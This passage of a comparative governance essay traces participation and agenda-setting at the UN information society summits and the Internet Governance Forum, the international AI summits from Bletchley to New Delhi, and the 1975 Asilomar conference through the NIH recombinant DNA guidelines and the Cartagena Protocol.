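The formal rules changed little, but practice became less strict. In February 2003 the preparatory committee created a Civil Society Bureau to deal with the governments' bureau. *Civil Society Wins a Place at WSIS Table* (Capdevila, 2003) reported that the committee's president, Adama Samassékou of Mali, thought this might be the session's most important achievement. Some chairs also adopted a stop-and-go method, in which governments formally paused negotiating a paragraph, heard observers on it and then resumed. The Register (2003) reported that by September Samassékou hoped this approach would become a model for reform across the United Nations.

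These concessions depended on the goodwill of whoever chaired the meeting. Civil society groups submitted 96 proposals for the Geneva declaration and found none of them in the draft. Some wanted to walk out, but in the end the groups wrote their own declaration, which the summit president formally accepted.

Business sometimes fared no better. *Nations Chafe at U.S. Influence Over Internet* (Schenker, 2003) describes how Paul Twomey, the president of ICANN, which coordinated the domain name system, travelled for 20 hours from Vietnam to observe a preparatory meeting shortly before the Geneva summit of December 2003. Governments were discussing internet issues there, including who should run the domain name system. The officials in charge suddenly decided to exclude outsiders, and guards escorted Twomey out.

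A vote in September 2005 shows the two sides most clearly. The United States proposed accrediting the organisation Human Rights in China, which the secretariat had left off its list, saying the file was incomplete. China moved that the committee not consider any organisation missing from the list, and asked for a roll-call vote. WSIS's *Draft Interim Report of the Third Meeting of the Preparatory Committee* (2005) records that the motion passed by 52 votes to 35, with 35 abstentions. Brazil, India, Mexico, Russia and South Africa voted with China. The United States, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union voted against, and Japan, South Korea, Argentina and Chile abstained.

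Governments were voting on one politically awkward organisation, so the count probably exaggerates how many of them disliked civil society in general. The motion did not change the general rule on observers. At the same session, though, governments excluded non-state participants from several of the groups drafting the final text. This alarmed non-governmental organisations, as Capdevila (2005) reported in *Activists Denounce "Erosion" of NGO Participation in Summit*. In the main subcommittees, observers had about 45 minutes of speaking time for every six hours of meetings.

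### The Working Group on Internet Governance

The Geneva summit could not agree on who should oversee the internet, so it asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group to study the question before the second summit in Tunis. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part as individuals and "on an equal footing". The Indian economist and UN adviser Nitin Desai chaired the group, which met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005.

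The group's first task was to define internet governance, which it described as the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The wording is very close to Krasner's definition of a regime. The main addition is that governments, the private sector and civil society do the developing and applying, "in their respective roles". Accepting this definition therefore meant accepting that companies and civil society took part in governing the internet.

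The phrase about respective roles left much undefined. A government that wanted to keep decisions for itself could accept the roles the group then listed. The group gave governments public policymaking, oversight and treaties, companies self-regulation and the development of technology, and civil society tasks such as raising awareness and speaking for marginalised groups.

The group's definition was also broad. It covered spam, cybercrime, interconnection costs, freedom of expression and much else, although some participants in the debate wanted to limit the term to technical matters such as domain names and IP addresses. This breadth made the subject harder to settle in one negotiation, but it gave many more people a reason to attend.

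Oversight of the domain name system was much harder. The group noted that "for historical reasons" only one government authorised changes to the root zone file, and it agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. But it could not agree on a replacement, so it proposed four models.

1. A Global Internet Council, made up of governments, would take over the role of the US Department of Commerce and replace ICANN's governmental advisory committee.
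2. There would be no new oversight body, though the advisory committee might become stronger.
3. An International Internet Council, led by governments, would handle policy questions that touched on national interests, and the advisory committee might then be unnecessary.
4. Three linked bodies would share the work: a council of governments for public policy, an internationalised successor to ICANN for technical operation, and a forum for discussion among all participants.

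IP-Watch described options ranging from "status quo-plus" to primary oversight by governments, with the technical bodies beneath them. CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* noted that, just before the working group's report came out, the United States had said it had no intention of giving up control of the root zone file.

The members did agree on one recommendation, which was to create a global forum where everyone concerned could discuss internet policy. No such forum existed. The proposal was compatible with all four models, including the one that left ICANN alone, so governments could support it without giving up their positions on oversight.

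### What Tunis made of it

Negotiators in Tunis finished the chapter on internet governance on the night before the summit opened in November 2005. They asked the Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum rather than choosing any of the three models that would have created a new council. The forum's mandate, as given in its *Overview of IGF*, was for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". Another paragraph, which CircleID reproduced at the time, described the forum as "non-binding" and gave it no oversight function and no part in technical operations. The United States and ICANN kept control of the domain name system for the time being.

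Governments that had wanted a council received a second process, called "enhanced cooperation", through which states were to work together on public policy for the internet. The text did not settle what this meant in practice.

Each side could therefore be fairly satisfied. CircleID's commentator thought ICANN could believe it had survived and governments could believe they would have an equal role. But the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice expected the forum to be limited to "blowing hot air". Willie Currie of the APC, an international network of civil society groups working on internet access and rights, thought the outcome had to be judged by the balance of power among nations.

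Non-state participants had no right to negotiate on that last night, but they stayed in the room and could speak through friendly delegations. Kleinwächter argues that they had more influence than this suggests, because civil society members of the Working Group had written the key passages on the definition and the forum, which governments then copied unchanged into the Tunis text. He was a member of the group, so he is well informed but has a stake in the claim. If he is right, civil society had more effect by drafting as equals in a group of 40 than through three years as observers.

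### The missing subject at Athens

The new forum still needed an agenda. In May 2006 the Secretary-General appointed an advisory group of 46 members from governments, companies, civil society and the academic and technical communities, again under Desai. After two rounds of meetings, the group proposed an overall theme, "Internet Governance for Development", and four main topics: openness, security, diversity and access. The Internet Governance Forum met with this agenda in Athens from 30 October to 2 November 2006.

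Control of names and addresses, which had caused most of the trouble at the summit, had no main session. Diplomats call this subject "critical internet resources", and the forum's mandate expressly included it. BTW Media's *Athens 2006 and the First IGF Agenda* argues that leaving it out lowered the risk of repeating the summit's most hostile arguments, but also excluded a question that mattered to many developing countries. It adds that the surviving records show what people proposed and what the final programme contained, but are much less clear about who removed what and why. The Internet Governance Forum's *Athens Preparatory Contributions* lists comments on the agenda from both Brazil and Russia.

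The omission of critical resources lasted one year. According to UN News' *Inclusive preparation process backed for UN-created Internet Governance Forum* (2007), Desai told reporters in February 2007 that the forum could not negotiate over critical resources because it was not a negotiating body, but that "there is nothing which is off the table". The second forum, which Brazil hosted in Rio de Janeiro in November 2007, gave the subject a main session. During preparations for the third, the APC listed critical resources among the themes that participants had already "explored extensively", and saw little value in another plenary on them.

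This case is useful because the first agenda clearly left out a subject and the omission had almost no lasting effect. The subject was in the forum's mandate, the host changed, and no single government could block a session topic. The low stakes also mattered, since discussing the root zone file in Rio did not bring anyone closer to controlling it. The Tunis decision that the forum would have no powers has lasted much longer than the Athens decision about what to discuss.

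### From five years to permanence

The forum began with a five-year mandate, which the General Assembly extended by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015. Each time, governments argued again about who could take part in the review.

When a UN commission set up a working group on improving the forum, it invited only governments. Non-state participants and some governments protested, and the commission then admitted 15 representatives of business, civil society and the technical community. For the ten-year review of the summit, the General Assembly decided in 2014 that governments would negotiate the outcome and hold "informal interactive consultation" with everyone else. This decision prompted Kleinwächter's complaint that the United Nations was sailing backwards. He made nearly the same complaint in June 2025 in *Enhancing Multistakeholder Cooperation* (Kleinwächter, 2025), warning that the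 twenty-year review risked producing "two parallel processes", one of negotiation and one of consultation.

That review ended on 17 December 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). It made the Internet Governance Forum "a permanent forum of the United Nations", with a continuing secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. It reaffirmed the Working Group's 2005 definition, including its reference to respective roles, and declared that internet governance must continue to be global and multistakeholder. It asked the forum to report its outcomes to other UN bodies but gave it no power to make decisions.

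The document called for more participation by people from developing countries and underrepresented groups. It also asked the forum to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", which could give governments a more distinct place in the forum. Funding remained unsettled, as the Assembly asked for staff and resources under normal UN budget procedures and invited the Secretary-General to propose a way of funding the forum sustainably.

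According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, the Assembly adopted the text by consensus despite objections and set the next high-level review for 2035. As in 2005, different parties interpreted the text differently. The RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, read it as supporting a multilateral approach to internet governance, which usually means one led by governments.

### Who can afford to attend

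Open participation most helps organisations that can pay to travel. Cammaerts and Carpentier examined the attendance lists for the first phase of the summit and found 595 civil society organisations that had attended a meeting or submitted a document. Europe, with 11 percent of the world's population, had 49 percent of these organisations. African organisations made up about 40 percent of those that showed an interest in the summit, but only 17 percent of those that became active.

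The imbalance was greater among individuals. Of the 3,205 civil society participants at the Geneva summit, 62 percent came with Western European organisations. One media body based in Switzerland accounted for 507 people, but without it the share would still have been about 54 percent. The median Western European organisation sent three people, while the median organisation from sub-Saharan Africa sent one. Staying involved also took resources, and only 40 organisations, or 7 percent of the active ones, attended all three preparatory meetings and the summit.

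These figures cover only one summit, held in an expensive city in 2003, and they count people without measuring influence. Geneva's location explains some of the European majority. Still, the Working Group heard the same complaint and listed cost, distance and the frequency of meetings among the barriers to taking part. The 2025 outcome document again cites financial and technical constraints, including those on the governments of developing countries. A ministry with two or three officials for all digital policy cannot follow a dozen forums as a large technology company can.

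Cammaerts and Carpentier divide what is often called "participation" into access (being able to attend), consultation (having one's opinion heard) and participation proper (being able to influence the outcome). They conclude that the summit widened access and consultation, but that power remained too unequal for the process to be called participation. By these definitions, the Working Group offered participation in drafting, while the forum offers everyone equal access to a discussion that has no binding outcome to influence.

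### Did the choice of 2002 matter?

In 2002, governments could have returned to the closed meetings of the 1990s or adopted the draft that gave observers more access. Complete exclusion was already unlikely, because the General Assembly had invited non-state participants the year before and a G8 task force on the digital divide had included companies and civil society since 2000. The first meeting mainly decided how much access these participants would get. The options were wider in 2005, since three of the Working Group's four models would have created a new council led by governments.

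The growth of local forums also reinforced the choice. By 2025 there were more than 170 national, regional and youth forums around the global one, each with organisers who had a reason to want it to continue. According to Digital Watch's *Knowledge Café*, participants in a consultation that year named these forums among the main achievements of the open model and recalled that nobody had at first expected the model to survive. The protests that opened the working group on improving the forum are an example of such a constituency taking action.

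Annex I stayed in force until states agreed on something else, but the forum would have expired in 2010, 2015 or 2025 if governments had done nothing. Each time, governments had to choose to keep it, including those that had wanted a council instead. The forum is now permanent, so closing it would require a decision.

The third test, whether the choice outlived its causes, gives a mixed result. One original cause was the quarrel over American control of the root zone file, which the forum helped negotiators put aside. That control ended in October 2016, when the US government let its contract with ICANN expire and left oversight to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, users and governments. The forum has continued for a decade since. But the broader division persists, as Western governments and business mostly favour the open model and Russia and China favour more state control.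 Another choice of 2002, that only states negotiate, has lasted just as long but fails the test completely. Governments wanted to control the text then and still do, which explains the result without crediting the first meeting.

The forum may have survived because open participation gave thousands of people a stake in it, and they defended the forum at each review. Another possible explanation is that it threatened nobody. The United States could accept it in 2005 because it left ICANN alone, and governments that wanted more control could accept it because they remained free to pursue that control elsewhere, as some did at a telecommunications treaty conference in 2012.

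Enhanced cooperation, the other half of the Tunis bargain, was agreed in the same text on the same night and might have given governments real influence over the internet's core. A working group on the subject, which also had non-state members, failed to agree even on non-binding recommendations, and Kleinwächter blames disagreement among governments. A second group ended the same way in 2018. Meanwhile the Internet Governance Forum, which could not shift power, was extended three times, the last time permanently. Governments also closed the drafting sessions in 2005, 2014 and 2025, whenever there was a text to negotiate. This evidence favours the second reading.

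ICANN does not fit that reading well, because it makes important decisions and companies, engineers and users take part in making them. But its open model was in place before most governments cared about internet governance, and the United States protected it for its first 18 years. Founders may find it easier to admit outsiders to a powerful body before states have learned what it controls. The second reading also does not explain why governments made the forum permanent, since they could have saved money by letting a harmless meeting lapse. They probably kept it because some of them listened to the organisers of the local forums.

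## Whom the AI summits invited

The British government drew up the guest list for the Bletchley Park summit without needing other states' approval, whereas governments negotiated for months over who could observe the UN information society summit. Later hosts didn't have to follow the British list, so anything that stayed the same from one AI summit to the next needs an explanation.

### The Bletchley list

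The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists attendees from 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Seventeen of the 46 were universities or university institutes, including three entries for Oxford. The others included the Royal Society, the Alignment Research Center, which studies risks from advanced AI, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI systems. Three governments came from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and one from Latin America (Brazil). About 150 people attended, so most organisations can have sent only one person.

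In its introduction to the summit, the UK government promised "a small and focused discussion" among around 100 participants who had already given the subject some thought. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, added that the venue was small, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Clifford said that the only companies present would be those "building the most powerful models", and that the aim was to scrutinise them properly, not to "pull up the drawbridge". The final list was less strict and included Sony, Salesforce, the data firm Palantir and the trade association techUK.

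People who were not invited could give their views beforehand. The UK government held four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and took questions on social media. It then published a summary of what people had raised, warning that it represented neither official policy nor a consensus. In an open letter covered by North Edinburgh News, more than 100 organisations and experts called the summit a "closed door event" dominated by big technology companies.

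Academic and civil society bodies slightly outnumbered companies on the full list. The complaint that companies dominated fits the second day better, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group to discuss testing new AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants. According to the chair's summary, civil society representatives also attended that day's meeting of leaders and developers, but the testing statement names none of them.

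### The invitation to China

Sunak's government invited China despite opposition within his party. HuffPost UK reported that James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. A week before the summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that a serious strategy required "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

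Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. Liz Truss asked Sunak, her successor, to cancel China's invitation. According to The Independent, Truss wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She added that the concerns that had led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should also have guided the guest list.

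Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) accepted that inviting China might look contradictory. British strategy papers described China as an "epoch-defining" challenge, and the United States had just tightened controls on advanced chip exports to the country. But Chatham House thought Britain could not become a leader in AI regulation without involving China in some way.

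GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* describes a discussion before the summit in which several experts thought the summit might be a "unique and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. China was likely to be absent from discussions at the OECD and the G7, and they expected it to be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun writing without it. This argument implies path dependence, in that adding a major power gets harder with time. One participant disagreed and opposed inviting China.

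In the United States, some doubted that China's presence would achieve much. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quoted Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, who said that American diplomats thought China routinely put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared concerns. Drexel also suggested that safety talks might give China time to work on its own AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while on bad terms.

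China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, who shared a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, at the opening plenary. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation asked for more representation of developing countries.

What Wu did on the second day is less clear. The UK government had scheduled two parallel meetings, one for Sunak's small group and one for technology secretary Michelle Donelan and her foreign counterparts. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries", and Wu did not appear in the official photograph. But Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that, according to the Chinese science ministry, he attended a ministerial meeting that day. This was probably Donelan's meeting, although the headline refers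 to the leaders' meeting.

China joined two of the five main texts from the first three summits. It signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and, as RTHK (2025) reported, the final statement in Paris. It did not join the Bletchley testing statement or either Seoul text. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the Seoul organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders' meeting. Its signatories were the ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement, a group in which the hosts had not included China.

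The Seoul ministerial statement on severe AI risks is different because China took part in the meeting but did not sign. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, and all of them except China are among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### What the attendance figures count

The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley, and its leaders met online. The balance among the guests also changed. Seoul's participants list has 18 companies and industry bodies but only nine academic and civil society bodies, down from 46 at Bletchley six months earlier.

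Documents differ on how many states attended the Seoul summit. The UK government's programme mentions 30 countries at the ministers' session. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* counted 21 delegations, including those of the European Union and the United Nations, and 22 people from companies, universities and civil society. Eight of the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement are not on the participants list, so the list of signatories does not reliably show who attended.

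France wanted a much larger event. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. China Daily (2025), citing the organiser, counted 1,000 people from the private sector and civil society alone, and listed the representatives of nearly 100 countries separately. The first day was a forum for all kinds of participants and the second was for heads of state and government, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). More than 800 people had joined preparatory groups from the summer of 2024.

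*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants. It was the first of the summits that people could attend without an invitation, and it included an exhibition, the AI Expo. Very few of the participants can have been negotiators. The declaration had 91 endorsements from countries and organisations, and even if each endorser had sent 100 people, they would have made up about 1.5 percent of the total.

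| Summit | People | What the number covers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 150 | Invited representatives of all kinds | 28 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 21 delegations and 22 other people | The ministers' session | 20 to 30, depending on the document |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 | All participants, or only those from outside government | About 100 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 | Recorded attendance at an event open to the public | 91 endorsements, including organisations |

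### Did a short list make agreement easier?

All 28 countries at Bletchley agreed to its declaration. Britain persuaded the United States, China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the same text, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) considered a major diplomatic achievement. In Paris, the United States and Britain did not sign the final statement, and CSIS thinks the summit's size made consensus much more difficult.

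The number of guests is a weak explanation for those two refusals. Both governments objected to what the text contained or left out, and both would have been invited to any smaller summit. The United States had also changed presidents three weeks earlier. A shorter guest list did not guarantee agreement either, since China refused to sign at Seoul, which had fewer guests than Bletchley.

The two Bletchley texts are better evidence for the claim. Twenty-eight countries backed a general declaration, but only ten backed the more specific plan to test AI models. Small groups may therefore help when a text calls for government action. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the hosts had chosen those ten as like-minded countries, and they might have agreed just as readily in a larger group.

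The first list may also have given companies a lasting place at the summits. Companies and industry bodies made up 43 percent of the organisations, excluding governments, on the Bletchley list and 60 percent at Seoul. The Independent's *Paris AI summit sees world leaders meet with tech figures* names OpenAI head Sam Altman among the guests, alongside US vice president JD Vance and Chinese vice premier Zhang Guoqing. In New Delhi, company chiefs attended the main discussions on the fourth day.

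The Bletchley list probably did not cause this. Sunak's government wanted companies there because they built the models and, as he said, were the only ones testing them. Companies still build the most capable models, so a host starting from scratch in 2026 would probably have invited them too. Under the third test, whether a choice outlived its original causes, the companies' place is little evidence of the first meeting's influence.

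The companies' role at the summits changed more than their attendance did. Clifford wanted them at Bletchley so that others could scrutinise them. At Seoul, 16 companies made commitments on frontier AI safety, and many had complied by the Paris summit. But CSIS notes that none of them presented its safety framework in Paris. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products.

### Who was missing from Bletchley?

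The other claim is that the first invitation list left out most countries and so created demand for a different agenda. Of the United Nations' 193 member states, 28 attended Bletchley, or about 15 percent. But a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament pointed out that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. This was largely because India and China were among them.

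Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher, argued just before the Bletchley summit that it would appeal only to a narrow set of countries, while China was already working with developing countries on AI governance. President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October, the day after the United States updated its chip export controls. Demand for an alternative therefore existed before the summit, although a narrow guest list may have strengthened it.

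The later hosts are another problem for this claim. South Korea, France and India each broadened the agenda, but none of them was reacting to its own exclusion, since all three had been at Bletchley and India had also co-chaired the Paris summit.

The short guest list may still have helped these hosts, because it left about 165 governments that had never attended an AI summit. A host that wanted a large event could invite them, and the attendance in Paris suggests that many were interested. Their attendance does not show that they wanted a different agenda, since attending a summit takes little effort and governments do it for many reasons.

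### Open doors in New Delhi

The Indian organisers described their aim as "democratization". Their summit was the first in the series held in a country of the global majority, a term for the parts of the world outside the West, and the government argued that "middle powers" could reshape the global order in AI. The organisers could fairly say that students and small companies could attend the New Delhi event without an invitation, unlike the one at Bletchley.

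Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed this openness but, as Alanoca and Okolo report, criticised the organisers for keeping civil society organisations out of the main discussions on the day the company chiefs attended. She also noted that the dates coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made it hard for some people to come. Nelson made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, held in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

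Alanoca and Okolo criticize corporate influence on AI and want civil society groups to help design the next agenda, so their account represents one side of the argument. But the complaint about the fourth day is specific, and it resembles what CSIS saw in Paris, where investors and companies looked for business at the official summit while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit" at side events. Alanoca and Okolo add that such events have become more formal, citing AI Safety Connect and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium.

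Civil society groups had places at the Bletchley summit but could not count on them at later summits. The New Delhi summit greatly widened access, but this gave the groups little influence over the main discussions.

Geneva, the host of the 2027 summit, is one of the world's most expensive cities. Alanoca and Okolo warn that visas and travel costs will keep some people away unless the organisers support them.

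### What later hosts kept

The summits stayed small only through Seoul and were invitation-only until New Delhi. No rule required either practice, and hosts had good reasons to abandon them. A large summit brings publicity and investors, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion at its summit.

Later hosts continued to invite company chiefs alongside ministers, and to invite both the United States and China. China's inclusion is more likely than the companies' to be an effect of the first meeting, because Britain could realistically have left China out in 2023. Truss and others wanted to exclude it, and the G7 was already discussing AI without it. Once China had attended, leaving it out of the next summit would have been a public snub. At Seoul the British government described China's participation as "building on the approach that started at Bletchley", and China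 sent a vice premier to Paris, more senior than Wu, its representative at Bletchley.

However, China is still one of the leading AI powers, which was the original reason for inviting it, and hosts as ambitious as France and India might have invited it whatever Britain had done. The habit of working in a small group may also have survived in a less visible form. More than 1,000 people came to Paris, but the steering committee that helped prepare the summit had about 30 countries and international institutions, roughly the number of governments at Bletchley.

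## How the first description of the problem persisted in biosafety

Five biologists chose both the participants and the agenda for the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and they described the problem as one of laboratory safety. Twenty years later, the governments in the UN's biodiversity convention gave treaty negotiators a different but similarly narrow description, centred on modified organisms that cross borders. Both descriptions have partly lasted, although American officials relaxed most of the rules based on the first description within a few years of issuing them.

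### What the Asilomar organisers left out

Researchers often put recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some colleagues worried that an escaped strain might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In a letter published in July 1974, he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments and called for an international meeting. The letter's title, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", described the problem the same way the meeting later did.

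Berg organised the conference with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer, under the National Academy of Sciences. About 150 scientists attended, most of them molecular biologists, according to ISAAA AfriCenter, an African organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and sixteen journalists. Nearly all the scientists therefore worked in or close to the field they were to propose rules for.

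At the opening session, Baltimore told participants that biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings were peripheral to the meeting. Commercial use received little attention either. The organisers' *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical applications yet, though they were likely to have some. But Stanford and the University of California had already applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, and the first company built on it, Genentech, opened in 1976.

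Berg later defended the narrow agenda by pointing to the shortage of time and the urgency of the safety question. This defence is reasonable, because the participants had less than four days, the moratorium was holding up research, and few of them had any expertise in ethics or arms control. A separate treaty also covered biological weapons, and it came into force a month after the conference. The treaty did not remove the danger, though, because the Soviet Union had joined it while secretly building a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

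Others at the time wanted a broader discussion. Science for the People, a group of left-wing American scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking for laboratory workers and the public to take part in the decisions. A few months later, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. A wider agenda was therefore a real alternative in 1975, although the organisers had largely ruled it out before the conference began.

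### Containment to match the risk

If the problem is that a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory, the natural remedy is containment. The participants agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Since nobody had good data on the risks, the estimates rested mostly on where the DNA came from and what it might do in its new host.

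The summary statement set out four levels of risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed only ordinary precautions, such as wearing lab coats and not eating in the laboratory. For low-risk work, researchers were to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and to use safety cabinets for procedures likely to produce a fine spray. Moderate-risk work called for gloves and laboratories under negative air pressure, so that air would flow in when a door opened. At the highest level, researchers would pass through airlocks, change their clothes and shower before leaving. The organisers also asked scientists to put off a few kinds of experiment, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and genes for toxins.

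Brenner and others added a second line of defence, biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, along with carrier DNA that could multiply only in those bacteria. If a careless technician let the bacteria escape, they would die. No suitably weakened strain existed in February 1975, so the participants were relying partly on a technology that had not yet been invented. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, produced one the next year after considerable difficulty.

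On the last morning, the participants voted on the provisional statement, and only a handful opposed it. The statement had probably gained support from a session in which lawyers warned the scientists that victims of an accident could sue. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records that an executive committee of the Academy approved the text on 20 May.

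### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

The Asilomar statement had no legal force, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, could make the statement's principles a condition of grants. An NIH advisory committee met the day after Asilomar ended. Its first full draft of guidelines, that July, drew protests from scientists who thought it weaker than the Asilomar statement, and the committee tightened it in December. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

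The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (a sealed one), and three levels of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required weakened bacteria and a test showing that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same result in tests on animals or people.

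A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. If someone spilled that amount of an EK2 strain, up to ten cells might still preserve the inserted DNA. The standard greatly reduced the danger from a spill but did not remove it, so the NIH combined physical and biological containment. For random pieces of DNA from primates, researchers needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. For DNA from bacteria that already swapped genes with *E. coli* in nature, P1 with EK1 was enough.

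The NIH also prohibited several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. Those who broke the guidelines lost NIH funds, so the guidelines did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everyone, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed.

Some local governments were less willing to leave the matter to the NIH. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of citizens to review them. The biologists no longer controlled who took part in the debate, and none of the board's members worked in the field. But the board kept the biologists' description of the problem, and its main question was still whether the research endangered public health. In early 1977 the city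 let the research go ahead with some extra precautions.

By then the estimated risk was falling. In 1977, infectious disease specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, whatever DNA researchers put into it. The same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium was less likely to produce a working animal protein by accident. NIH researchers also fed and injected mice with bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found very little infection.

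The NIH accordingly revised the guidelines in December 1978, lowering many containment levels and exempting some experiments. In 1980 it let researchers do most work with E. coli K-12 under P1 conditions, and in 1981 it exempted much of that work from the guidelines. Baltimore and the microbiologist Allan Campbell then proposed making compliance voluntary. The NIH rejected the proposal in 1982 but relaxed the guidelines again, replacing the remaining prohibitions with a requirement for review.

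The containment rules weakened because the officials in charge still described the problem as the chance of a laboratory accident. Given that description, evidence that accidents were unlikely to do harm was a good reason to stop controlling an experiment. Someone worried about weapons, human alteration or commercial ownership would have learned little from the experiments with mice. But the rules had never been meant to address those concerns, so those concerns could not easily delay the revisions.

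### The mandate of 1995

International work on the later treaty began with the Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments adopted in May 1992, not with terms set at Asilomar. The convention's members agreed to consider a protocol on the "safe transfer, handling and use" of living modified organisms that might harm biodiversity. The same article mentioned "advance informed agreement", meaning that a country would consent before a modified organism arrived. The convention thus named what became the treaty's main instrument, as an earlier text had done in the climate talks.

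Governments disagreed about whether to have a protocol and what it should cover. Many developing countries wanted binding rules on the handling and use of modified organisms within countries, as well as on trade, and feared that companies would test the organisms on their territory. Some industrialised countries preferred voluntary technical guidelines. At an expert meeting in Madrid in July 1995, many delegations also asked for provisions on socio-economic effects and on liability for damage, but they could not get general agreement.

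In Jakarta in November 1995, the members gave a working group a mandate to negotiate a protocol "specifically focusing on transboundary movement" of living modified organisms that might harm biodiversity, with advance informed agreement as its main procedure. They also told the group to avoid unnecessary damage to biotechnology research. The mandate gave developing countries the treaty they wanted but, as a concession to reluctant governments, limited it mostly to movement across borders.

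Each part of that description excluded something. The word "living" left out products such as oil pressed from modified soya beans. The word "transboundary" gave negotiators little reason to deal with crops that a country develops and plants at home. The reference to biodiversity made it harder to discuss farmers' incomes or the ownership of seeds. Delegates could still raise these subjects, and did for four years, but they had to argue that each belonged in the protocol.

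The talks failed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, mainly over trade in grain. The United States, which had not joined the convention, worked with Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay as the Miami Group. Its members exported crops or expected to, and did not want to ask permission for each shipment. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003.

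### How the Cartagena Protocol works

Advance informed agreement applies before the first deliberate shipment of a living modified organism, such as seeds for planting or live fish, to be released into the importing country's environment.

1. The exporting country, or the exporter under that country's law, notifies the importing country's authority in writing. The notice describes the organism, the modification, its intended use and an existing risk assessment.
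2. The authority acknowledges the notice within 90 days and indicates whether it will follow its own rules or the protocol's procedure.
3. The importing country bases its decision on a scientific risk assessment of that organism. It can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it.
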